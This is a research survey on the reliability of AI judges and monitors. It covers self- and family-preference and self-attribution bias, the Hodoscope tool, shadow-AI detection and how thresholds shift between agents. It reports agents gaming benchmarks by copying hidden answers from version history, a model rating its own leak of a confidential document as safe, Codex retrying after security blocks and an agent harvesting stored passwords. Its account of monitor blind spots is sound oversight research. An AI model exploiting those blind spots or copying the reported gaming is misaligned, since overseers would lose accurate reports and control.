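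In one published example, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer left out both topics but contained no false statements. Among the judges, o3 rated it compliant, while Claude judged that omitting well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another example, the answer gave a simplified account of how a bank assesses loans. Claude found no problem, but o3 flagged the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights.

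The requests were chosen to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday conversations. o3 also judged answers from its developer's models, including o3 itself. The next section examines whether AI judges favour such answers.

The rule for combining several judges' verdicts can matter more than the choice of judge. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority of judges found fault with all five models' answers 9.7% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

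Judges agree much more when the question is plain. For *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judged whether models had complied with 140 requests, and agreed on 95%. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) included the same two models in a panel of six and asked the vaguer question of whether a response was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.60 in English for requests about overt harms such as violence, but −0.04 for automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

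Claude Haiku caused some of that disagreement by labelling most of these responses unsafe because a language model shouldn't give such advice. The word "safe" doesn't settle whether that is right, and models trained by different developers can reach different verdicts on such questions.

Sometimes the policy contradicts itself, and then no verdict is correct. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the Model Spec into 405 rules and looked for pairs of rules with equal authority that no response could satisfy together. A language model proposed 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. Under one rule, the model should change only what the user asked it to change, and under another, code should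 run. A monitor could flag the model whether or not it fixed the error.

Xie and colleagues warn against treating disagreement between models as proof that a policy is flawed, because models may differ only in their training. Agreement doesn't show that a policy is sound either, since models may all resolve a contradiction in the same way. Judges can also agree on a reading that defeats the policy's purpose. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested models against a passage of the Model Spec that tells them to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. AI judges marked several models' answers as violations because the answers explained how to perform CPR.

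## Do AI judges favour their own model family and their own actions?

In the Model Spec tests described above, OpenAI's o3 flagged fewer answers from OpenAI's models than Claude did. This could be favouritism or general leniency, and it is unclear which because o3 did not rate answers from other developers' models.

Researchers call it self-preference when a judge favours its own output, and family preference when it favours output from related models, such as those within Google's Gemma family or Alibaba's Qwen family. To measure either preference, they have to separate it from the quality of the answers and the strictness of the judge.

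### Holding the answer fixed

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

No judge rated its own output. A Qwen judge might see an answer from another Qwen model, but never one it had written.

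Each comparison shares one point between two answers. An answer gets the whole point if the judge picks it in both orders, and half a point if the judge's choice changes when the order is swapped. P(j,c) is the average that the judge from family j gives to answers from family c:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is judge j's general generosity, b_c is the general strength of family c's answers, and γ_jc is the effect specific to that pairing of judge and candidate. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms for each judge and for each candidate. Every judge has the same number of points to give out, so μ = 0.5 and a_j = 0.

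The obvious test of favouritism in family f compares what its judge gives its own family with what the same judge gives the other three:

P(f,f) − average P(f,c) for the other candidates
= (b_f + γ_ff) + (b_f + γ_ff)/3
= 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

The result includes b_f, so a judge looks biased whenever its family writes good answers. The alternative is to keep the candidate the same and compare judges:

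P(f,f) − average P(j,f) for the other judges
= (b_f + γ_ff) − (b_f − γ_ff/3)
= 4/3 × γ_ff

Now b_f cancels, leaving only the special pairing. The table gives both comparisons in percentage points, and its last column is calculated from the first column of figures.

| Family | Points from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Same answers, different judges | Same judge, different answers |
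|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |

When the answers are held fixed, all four families do better with their own judge, by an average of 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The last column overstates the bias of Qwen's judge and hides that of Yi's because it also reflects the quality of the answers. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so on this measure an unbiased Qwen judge would have scored +8.4 and an unbiased Yi judge −8.0.

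About a quarter of that gap comes from the other judges. When Yi's judge compares a Qwen answer with a Yi answer, any preference for Yi lowers Qwen's average. A neutral judge, with no family in the contest, would give each family 50% of the points on average. The families' own judges gave them 55%, an advantage of about 5 points.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Smaller judges, run at higher numerical precision on a third of the prompts, produced a gap of 6.6 points. Leaving out Qwen's judge reduced the gap to 3.7 points. The gap was positive in all 72 ways of analysing the data, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

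### Familiar wording

A judge might favour its own family's answers because they are written the way it would write them. Awuni and colleagues measured this familiarity by average surprisal, which served earlier as an insider threat score. Answers from the judge's own family averaged 0.69 nats per token and answers from other families averaged 1.38, so judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave those in other families' answers.

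In a statistical model that controlled for quality, length and style, sharing a model family with the judge raised an answer's odds of support by about 35%. Adding predictability to the model reduced this to about 12%, and the log-odds coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

The researchers do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. Coefficients in this kind of model can change when a variable is added, for purely mathematical reasons. Something else could also make a text both predictable and persuasive. For example, if all Qwen models share a mistaken belief, an answer stating that belief will be easy for a Qwen judge to predict and will also seem correct. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

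Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, came close to this by having another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge gave to its own answers, minus the share that other strong models gave to those answers. Rewriting the answers in an "attractive" style cut self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B. A preference for familiar wording would explain the drop, although the rewriting may also have evened out the quality of the answers.

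In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Each model chose 20, and repeated this 30 times. A simple program could identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored every selection without knowing which model had made it.

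Two of the judges gave nearly everything the same scores. Among the other eight, self-preference averaged 0.003 on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But they did not measure surprisal, and every selection was made up of the same ready-written sentences. We would expect the same result if judges respond to familiar wording but the selections contain none. The average also combines large differences between judges, some of which favoured their own selections while others disfavoured them.

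### Could uncertain judges explain it?

Many self-preference studies look at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and count how often the judge votes for it anyway. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this. A model that can't answer a question may not be able to judge answers to it either, so some of those votes could be guesses. They therefore replaced the judge's own answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model, and had the judge compare it with the same rival answer:

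excess self-preference = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

On a set of maths problems, Gemma-2-9B gave its own wrong answers a 40.8% chance of being the better answer and other models' wrong answers a 42.4% chance. Its excess self-preference was therefore −1.6 points, although the 40.8% alone would look like serious bias.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

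That average includes judges that favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which count as reductions of more than 100%. These reductions offset the results of several larger models that kept much more of their bias. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 10 to 20 points on tests of coding, maths and general knowledge, or 31 to 40% of the original figures, though it had answered at most 50 questions wrongly on each test.

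Chen and colleagues found *less* self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted all comparisons, including those where the judge's own answer was better. Suppose a strong model's answer is worse in 20% of comparisons, and the model picks its own answer in 60% of those and 90% of the rest. It then picks its own answer in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84% of all comparisons, while its answer is better in 80%. Its overall bias is only 4 points, even though it picks its own answer in most of the cases where that answer is worse.

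The uncertainty criticism only partly applies to the crossed design used by Awuni and colleagues. A judge that guesses at random pulls every candidate's score towards 50%, so random guessing can't explain why the Gemma judge gave Gemma 54.3% when the other judges gave it 45.9%.

The design does not account for uncertainty that varies by question. Suppose Qwen has the better answer on 50 of 100 questions and Yi has it on the other 50. Each judge recognises the better answer if its own family wrote it, and otherwise guesses because it can't recognise the merits of an answer its family could not have produced. Qwen's judge will vote for Qwen about 75 times and Yi's judge will vote for Qwen about 25 times, a gap of 50 points, even though neither judge favours its own family's answers as such.

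Controlling for each family's average strength doesn't solve this, because the average doesn't show which questions are hard for that family's models. Awuni and colleagues also had people compare 400 pairs of answers, and two annotators agreed on 266 of them. Controlling for the human verdicts barely changed the family effect, whose coefficient was 0.370 before and 0.382 after. But while these verdicts indicate which answer was better, they don't show whether a particular judge could tell.

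The judges were unsure. As a panel, they matched the agreed human verdict on only 57% of those pairs, and individual judges reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge that picks the answer it favours with probability p each time will reverse with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's judge reversed 78.8% of the time, so it must often have been choosing whichever answer came first.

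Reversals count as ties, which also reduces the measured family effect. On the pairs where judges were consistent, the family gap was 21.1 points. But those pairs are a selected set in which Qwen's judge is over-represented, so 21.1 isn't a better estimate than 6.7.

No one has yet tested whether judges still vote more often for their own family's answer when an equally poor answer from another family is put against the same rival. Without that control, the 6.7 points could reflect preferences that judges share with their model family, gaps in knowledge that they share, or both.

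### Evidence from other tasks

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in newer models, also by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

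Every judge showed some self-preference, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also tended to rank them first, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places. Judges favoured their own answers even without labels naming who wrote each one, and adding the labels slightly reduced the average self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions used for this test.

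When the researchers counted both models from a family as judges of its answers, the gap was 1.27 places. Ansari and colleagues caution that this includes the model that wrote each answer. Some arithmetic can separate the two. Let x be how many places higher the author ranks an answer than the six judges from other families do, and y the same for the author's sibling model. If both published averages weight all judgments equally, then:

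(x + y)/2 = 1.27
x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation has y/7 because the sibling is one of the seven other judges. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 places for the author and 1.2 for the sibling. Most of the apparent self-preference would then be family preference. However, the study doesn't control for uncertainty, and its comparison with doctors' ratings is unfinished, so it can't show whether a family's own judges are too generous or the others are too harsh.

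Other studies find little or no family advantage. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work out what 84 small neural networks do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each agent's description of a network's task matched a reference answer.

| Judge | Accepted from the GPT-5.4 agent | Accepted from the Gemini agent |
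|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 90% |

Each judge scored its own model 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, a difference of about nine verdicts in total. But when the judges scored the agents' descriptions of individual network components, Gemini gave both agents higher scores than the other judge did, and the gap was slightly larger for GPT-5.4 than for Gemini's own model. Khan and colleagues conclude that neither judge consistently favoured its own family.

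In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models rate anonymous plans for defending computer networks. Gemini and Grok slightly favoured their own plans, which the researchers call a minor deviation.

Family preference therefore seems to depend on the task. The clearest evidence for it comes from open-ended answers, where judges have the most discretion. They have less when they are given a reference answer, which may be why Khan and colleagues found so little family preference.

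### Judging an action as one's own

In the studies so far, judges compared different answers. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models in three formats:

- **New conversation:** the action appears in a user's message, and the model rates it.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
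- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in either of the last two formats than in a new conversation. Unlike self-preference, it involves no comparison with a rival answer. It also differs from familiarity, because an action is equally familiar to the model wherever it appears.

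In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely they were to be correct. Running each program's own tests showed which fixes worked. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated working from failing fixes with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning it rated a failing fix above a working one about 1% of the time. When the fix appeared as GPT-5's own work, the AUROC fell to 0.92 if the fix was in a previous turn and 0.89 if it was in the same turn, or error rates of about 8% and 11%. Presenting fixes as GPT-5's own work mainly raised its ratings of the failing ones.

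In another test, Khullar and colleagues used code containing planted comments that steered models into writing insecure software. They kept only the cases where the comments worked, then asked the model whether to approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own work. Because all of the code was insecure, every approval was a miss, and the test doesn't show whether false positives fell as well.

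Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before answering did not consistently reduce this bias.

The bias was usually strongest when the model really had produced the action. When the researchers presented GPT-5's fixes to Claude Sonnet 4 as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a model only on other models' work could therefore miss the bias that appears when it reviews its own. In tests of email scams and other computer tasks, however, ratings also shifted for actions the model had not produced.

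### Telling a model who wrote it

Stating who wrote the code had little effect on risk ratings in these tests. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The position of the action in the conversation had a much larger effect.

Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a second experiment with the story selections, they labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whoever had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores with it. For most judges, the "own" label raised scores compared with unlabelled selections, and the "other" label lowered them.

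The contradiction is mostly a matter of emphasis. A rise of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a 0-to-10 scale is 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale and lowered feasibility ratings. Telling a judge who wrote something can shift its scores a little, but much less than the largest shifts Khullar and colleagues saw when they moved an action into the model's own turn.

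### Preferring an answer and declining to flag an action

A judge's preference for its own family's answers does not translate directly into missed harm, because the judge only ranks answers, while a monitor compares each action with a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores risk from 0 to 10, flags anything at 5 or above, and scores its own family's actions half a point too low. Given two harmless actions with true risks of 2.0 and 2.3, it will wrongly rate the second as safer if its own family produced it, but it will flag neither. It will still flag an action from its own family with a true risk of 8, and will miss only those with a true risk of at least 5 but below 5.5.

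The 6.7-point family gap therefore can't be converted into a miss rate without knowing how far the bias moves each score and how many harmful actions lie just above the threshold. The comparisons by Awuni and colleagues and by Ansari and colleagues involved neither a threshold nor a decision to flag.

A monitor can also miss harm while ranking actions in the right order. If it scored all of its own actions 4 points too low, their order would stay the same, but an action with a true risk of 8 would score 4 and pass. The fivefold rise in approvals is closer to this kind of failure, because the model had to decide whether to let insecure code through. However, the model was reviewing its own work within one conversation, so the result doesn't show that a separate monitor would be equally lenient towards another model from its family.

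## Comparing AI agents with a reference group

AI monitors can miss kinds of misbehaviour that their training or instructions don't cover. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents fix real software bugs. One agent ran a command that lists a program's past changes, which included the official fix because of a faulty set-up. When the researchers showed this command to Claude Opus 4.6, the model labelled it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they described the exploit.

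The tool Hodoscope finds actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others. The groups can be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. A person then decides whether the actions it finds matter, instead of a model judging whether they are bad.

### How Hodoscope works

1. Hodoscope splits each trajectory into single actions, such as reading a file or running a command.
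2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent reason. It leaves out the names of files and programs, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
3. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Similar summaries get similar lists.
4. Hodoscope uses the embeddings to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together. It duplicates actions from smaller groups while drawing the map, so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
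5. For each group g, it estimates the density f_g(p), which measures how concentrated the group's actions are around point p. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

difference at p = f_g(p) − average f_h(p) over the other groups h

The map shows positive differences in red. A reviewer clicks on a few points in a red area, reads the summaries and original commands, and decides whether the agent did anything wrong. Hodoscope can also rank actions, giving priority to those that have a large density difference and are far from actions already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't keep seeing near-copies.

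Each density is relative to the group's own total, so a group doesn't stand out just because it is small, as it could with the autoencoders described earlier. The summaries are a possible weak point, because if the language model describes an exploit as ordinary research, the action may appear among ordinary research on the map.

### The Commit0 discovery

Commit0 is a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and found an unusually dense cluster of version-history commands from MiniMax-M2.5. The test's designers had left the original code in each library's history, and the model was copying it from there. The maintainers then removed the history and scored the models again.

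| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test may have 16 tasks. If it does, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight to three, and the other models lost two each. Any one model could have lost two tasks by chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because reviewers saw it copying the code, and because its running time almost quadrupled once the history was gone.

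### How much reviewing it saves

To measure the saving, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. Besides Commit0, they used two tests with known exploits, the SWE-bench case and ImpossibleBench. In the SWE-bench case, they compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others. In ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the coding tasks only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions on these impossible tasks with its actions on the original, solvable ones.

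| Test | Misbehaviour, share of actions | Hodoscope | No comparison group | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The fourth column shows a version that ranks actions by their density within their own group. It did about as well as the full tool on two of the three tests, where the exploit formed a dense cluster. The comparison group made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench.

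These figures also assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group. Someone who didn't know which of the 15 Commit0 models to suspect might have to start a separate list for each one. In all three tests the misbehaviour was concentrated in one group, which is the situation Hodoscope is designed for.

A reviewer's findings can then go into an AI monitor's instructions. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a monitoring prompt. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a much better monitor, fell from 0.97 to 0.93. At a false positive rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks.

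### Misbehaviour that both groups share

Subtracting one group from another removes whatever they have in common, good or bad. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, divide their actions as follows:

| Action | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 50% | 57% | 60% | −7 | −10 |
| Running tests | 32% | 34% | 39% | −2 | −7 |
| Writing progress notes | 10% | 1% | 1% | +9 | +9 |
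| Copying hidden answers | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0 | +8 |

Compared with B, model A stands out only for its harmless habit of writing notes. Its habit of copying answers doesn't stand out because B copies just as often. Compared with C, both habits stand out. If the comparison group includes both B and C, it copies answers in 4% of its actions on average. A's rate is 4 percentage points higher, a difference less than half as large as the one for notes.

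A reviewer might still reach the copying in the ranked list, but later, because Hodoscope by default gives an action with no density difference a tenth of the weight of the most distinctive action.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that a distinctive action may reflect a legitimate difference in strategy. A company that runs one model for everything could compare the model's behaviour across tasks, but this would not reveal a trick that the model uses equally often on every task.

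### An agent and a script that behave identically

Hodoscope's groups are known in advance, but a company looking for AI agents that staff have installed without permission must first work out which programs are agents. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that behaviour alone isn't always enough to tell.

They describe a running program p by two sets of facts, its behaviour β(p) and its identity ι(p). Behaviour includes which other programs it starts and how often it connects to the internet. Identity includes the name of the software and of the service it connects to. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if their behaviour is the same but their identities differ:

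β(a) = β(b), but ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

If an agent a and an ordinary script b behave identically, a detector f that uses only behaviour must give f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Across a set of such pairs, its false positive rate equals the share of agents it catches at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5 if ties count as half.

Canale and Soulis built three pairs of programs to test this on a Windows computer. Both programs in a pair run the same script, contact a remote service every few seconds and send harmless commands to the computer.

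| Script | The "agent" contacts | Its twin contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Anthropic's AI models | A catalogue of Python software |
| Node.js | Anthropic's AI models | A catalogue of JavaScript software |
| PowerShell | Mistral's AI models | Microsoft Graph, an ordinary Microsoft service |

The agents are synthetic. They contact the AI services with an invalid key and get an error back, so no model determines what they do. This makes the twins exact, but real agents may behave less like scripts.

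The full test had 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, including the three twins. The researchers ran it five times and counted the majority result. One behavioural rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. A broader rule flagged any program that met both conditions. The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is on a list of known AI services.

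| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged the agents that had twins, so they were bound to flag all three twins as well. The fourth false alarm was a routine software installation. Without the twins, the rules would have flagged one harmless program in six, so their false positive rate depends heavily on which programs the researchers included.

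Agent Detector's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. One earlier version wrongly flagged one of the harmless programs, another missed four of the agents, and the researchers corrected the tool after seeing those results. The tool caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. Even if the nine harmless programs were a random sample, zero false alarms would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 34%.

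Agent Detector can miss an agent when it can't identify the remote service. It missed one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. Some AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so to identify them the tool relies on the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up site names. In a six-minute test of agents using four such providers, it identified the connection in 168 of 288 scans, and never after the first five minutes. The tool normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open.

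Canale and Soulis accept that a more detailed behavioural detector might do better than their two rules. For example, text from a language model arrives in a stream, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of a response. Their argument rules out only detectors for which the two programs look identical.

### Authorisation and harm

Canale and Soulis ask "whether the tool is authorised", not whether its behaviour is malicious. An agent normally does what its user asked, with the user's own access rights. One company may approve a coding agent that another forbids, though the agent does the same work in both. A detector could never learn that difference from more behavioural data, because the difference lies in the companies' policies. Agent Detector therefore lets each company list its approved tools. When it finds an unapproved one, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but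 doesn't block anything.

This is a good answer for a company that wants an inventory of its AI tools, but an approved agent can still do something dangerous. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), a report from the security company Intezer, describes an agent that needed a login token stored on a Mac and copied every stored password and key into a temporary file to get it. A company would want to know about this even if it had approved the agent and the user had given the agent a legitimate task.

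### Tools calibrated on people

Many security tools were designed before AI agents were common, so their idea of normal comes from people and conventional software. The best-controlled evidence about how they treat agents comes from websites. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to tell humans from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude did ordinary web tasks such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. The detectors had never seen an AI agent. They labelled these shares of the sessions as bots:

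- a simple neural network: 60.9%
- SAINT, a more complex neural network: 65.5%
- a random forest, which combines many decision trees: 70.0%
- XGBoost, which builds its trees in sequence: 100%

The four detectors learned from the same kinds of humans and bots but classified agents very differently, so the reference population alone didn't determine the classification. Whether a "bot" label is a mistake depends on what the website's operator wants to block. If the operator wants to stop harmful visitors, these labels are all false positives. If the operator wants to keep out all automated visitors, the labels are correct and the agent sessions that weren't labelled "bot" are misses.

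When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third category and trained the detectors on examples of it, the detectors recognised every agent. They relied mainly on traces of the software that controls the browser, such as missing mouse movement, rather than on how Claude made decisions. The new category does not separate harmful agents from harmless ones. The experiment is also limited evidence about real websites, because the bots in the training data were simulated and the human sessions came from people solving visual puzzles.

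Cloudflare's commercial bot detection made the opposite kind of error, missing six of the seven AI browsing agents tested in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). The agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently enough from the students for the researchers' own classifier to detect all seven.

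Evidence about AI agents on company computers comes mainly from security vendors. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers a week in June 2026 when rules written to catch human attackers blocked actions by AI coding agents. The largest categories, by number of computers affected, were accessing stored passwords and other credentials (56.2%) and running suspicious commands (28.8%). In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows program that attackers often misuse. After several blocked attempts, it switched to another such program, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to suggest a human intruder, but coding agents now do it routinely.

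Sophos argues that some of these rules should stay as they are, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever does it. Its percentages are shares of the blocks that agents triggered, so they don't show how often the rules block harmless agent activity, or whether the rules block harmless human activity less often.

Intezer's data are larger but have a similar gap. Of 16.9 million security alerts, about 73,000 involved AI tools. Fishbein classed 94.1% of those as harmless activity, 5.8% as real risks and 0.02% as attacks. The 94.1% is the share of alerts that were false alarms. It isn't the false positive rate, because the data cover only actions that raised an alert. It also doesn't show that agents fare worse than people, because when attacks are rare, most alerts are false alarms in any group.

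Agents also complicate employee monitoring. They usually act through the user's account, so a tool may attribute their actions to the user. A detector that compares workers with their own past behaviour could flag someone just for starting to use an agent. Fishbein recommends running agents in a separate, restricted environment, partly so that analysts can tell the agent's actions from the user's. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that many security teams are still struggling to establish what normal agent activity looks like.

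No researcher or official body appears to have published a comparison of how often the same security tool wrongly flags people and AI agents doing the same harmless work. There also seem to be no published figures on how often banks' fraud detectors block legitimate purchases by AI agents.

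## What this implies for AI monitors that oversee unfamiliar agents

A company that has tuned an AI monitor on one AI agent may later use it to watch another. Its error rates can change when that happens, for these reasons:

1. A monitor's scores depend on its training and instructions. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning a monitor changed its verdicts on identical cases, and sometimes rewording its policy did too.
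2. AI agents do the same harmless work in different ways. They choose different tools, write differently and take different numbers of steps.
3. Some of those differences can affect the score, so a new agent's harmless runs may score higher or lower than the old agent's.
4. The operator chose the threshold using the old agent's scores, so the error rates measured at that threshold need not hold for the new agent.

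This argument does not show that any particular monitor misjudges a new agent, or in which direction its errors would move. The third step has to be measured for each monitor and agent. The human cases give a reason to measure it, because hate speech filters flagged harmless tweets more often when they were written in a dialect that the filters' labellers had misjudged. But an operator can't use those cases to estimate how large the effect would be for an AI agent.

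### Moving a threshold to a new agent

Suppose a monitor's scores follow N(0,1) for an agent's harmless runs and N(3.5,1) for its misbehaving runs. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless runs and 88% of the misbehaving ones. The operator then applies this threshold to two new agents. One works in a way unfamiliar to the monitor, which raises all its scores by 1, and the other works in a familiar way, which lowers all its scores by 1. The table assumes each agent does 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 100 of them.

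| Agent | False positive rate | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 88% | 99 | 47% |
| Unfamiliar (scores up by 1) | 9.2% | 99% | 915 | 10% |
| Familiar (scores down by 1) | 0.04% | 57% | 4 | 93% |

The monitor takes up reviewers' time with false alarms about the unfamiliar agent, but it misses more of the familiar agent's misbehaviour (43%). An operator who looked only at the alarms would think the monitor worked best on the familiar agent, because 93% of its alarms about that agent are right. The operator would not see the problem from AUROC either, since it is 0.99 for all three agents.

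*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports an extreme case of this. Its experiment took probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and moved them from one way of using the model to another. One probe still ranked cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its balanced accuracy at the old threshold was 50%. With perfect ranking, that can happen only if every score falls on the same side of the threshold, so the probe flags everything or nothing. Resetting only the threshold raised balanced accuracy to 97%. The experiment did not move probes between different agents.

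A monitor trained to recognise harm may miss it in a new form, so unfamiliar behaviour does not always raise scores. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guard models on agent trajectories, though many had been trained mainly on single prompts or short conversations. One of the models, ShieldGemma, caught under 10% of the unsafe trajectories.

### What researchers have measured

The best test would give several agents the same tasks, have several monitors read every run, and report the false positive and false negative rates for each agent-monitor pair. No published study appears to have done this, but a few come close.

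For *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 runs by agents built on six language models. Half of the runs contained a simulated backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an agent do something harmful, such as leaking data. Sanna reduced each run to 51 measurements, such as delays between steps and the variety of tools used, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on runs from the model they were trained on and 49.2% on runs from the other five, no better than guessing.

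Accuracy alone can't show whether the drop came from false alarms or missed threats. Half of the test runs were harmless, so a detector would score 50% whether it flagged every run by an unfamiliar agent or none. The detectors could also have learned differences in server speed rather than in the models' own behaviour, because the models ran on different companies' servers and timing varied more between models than the other kinds of measurement did.

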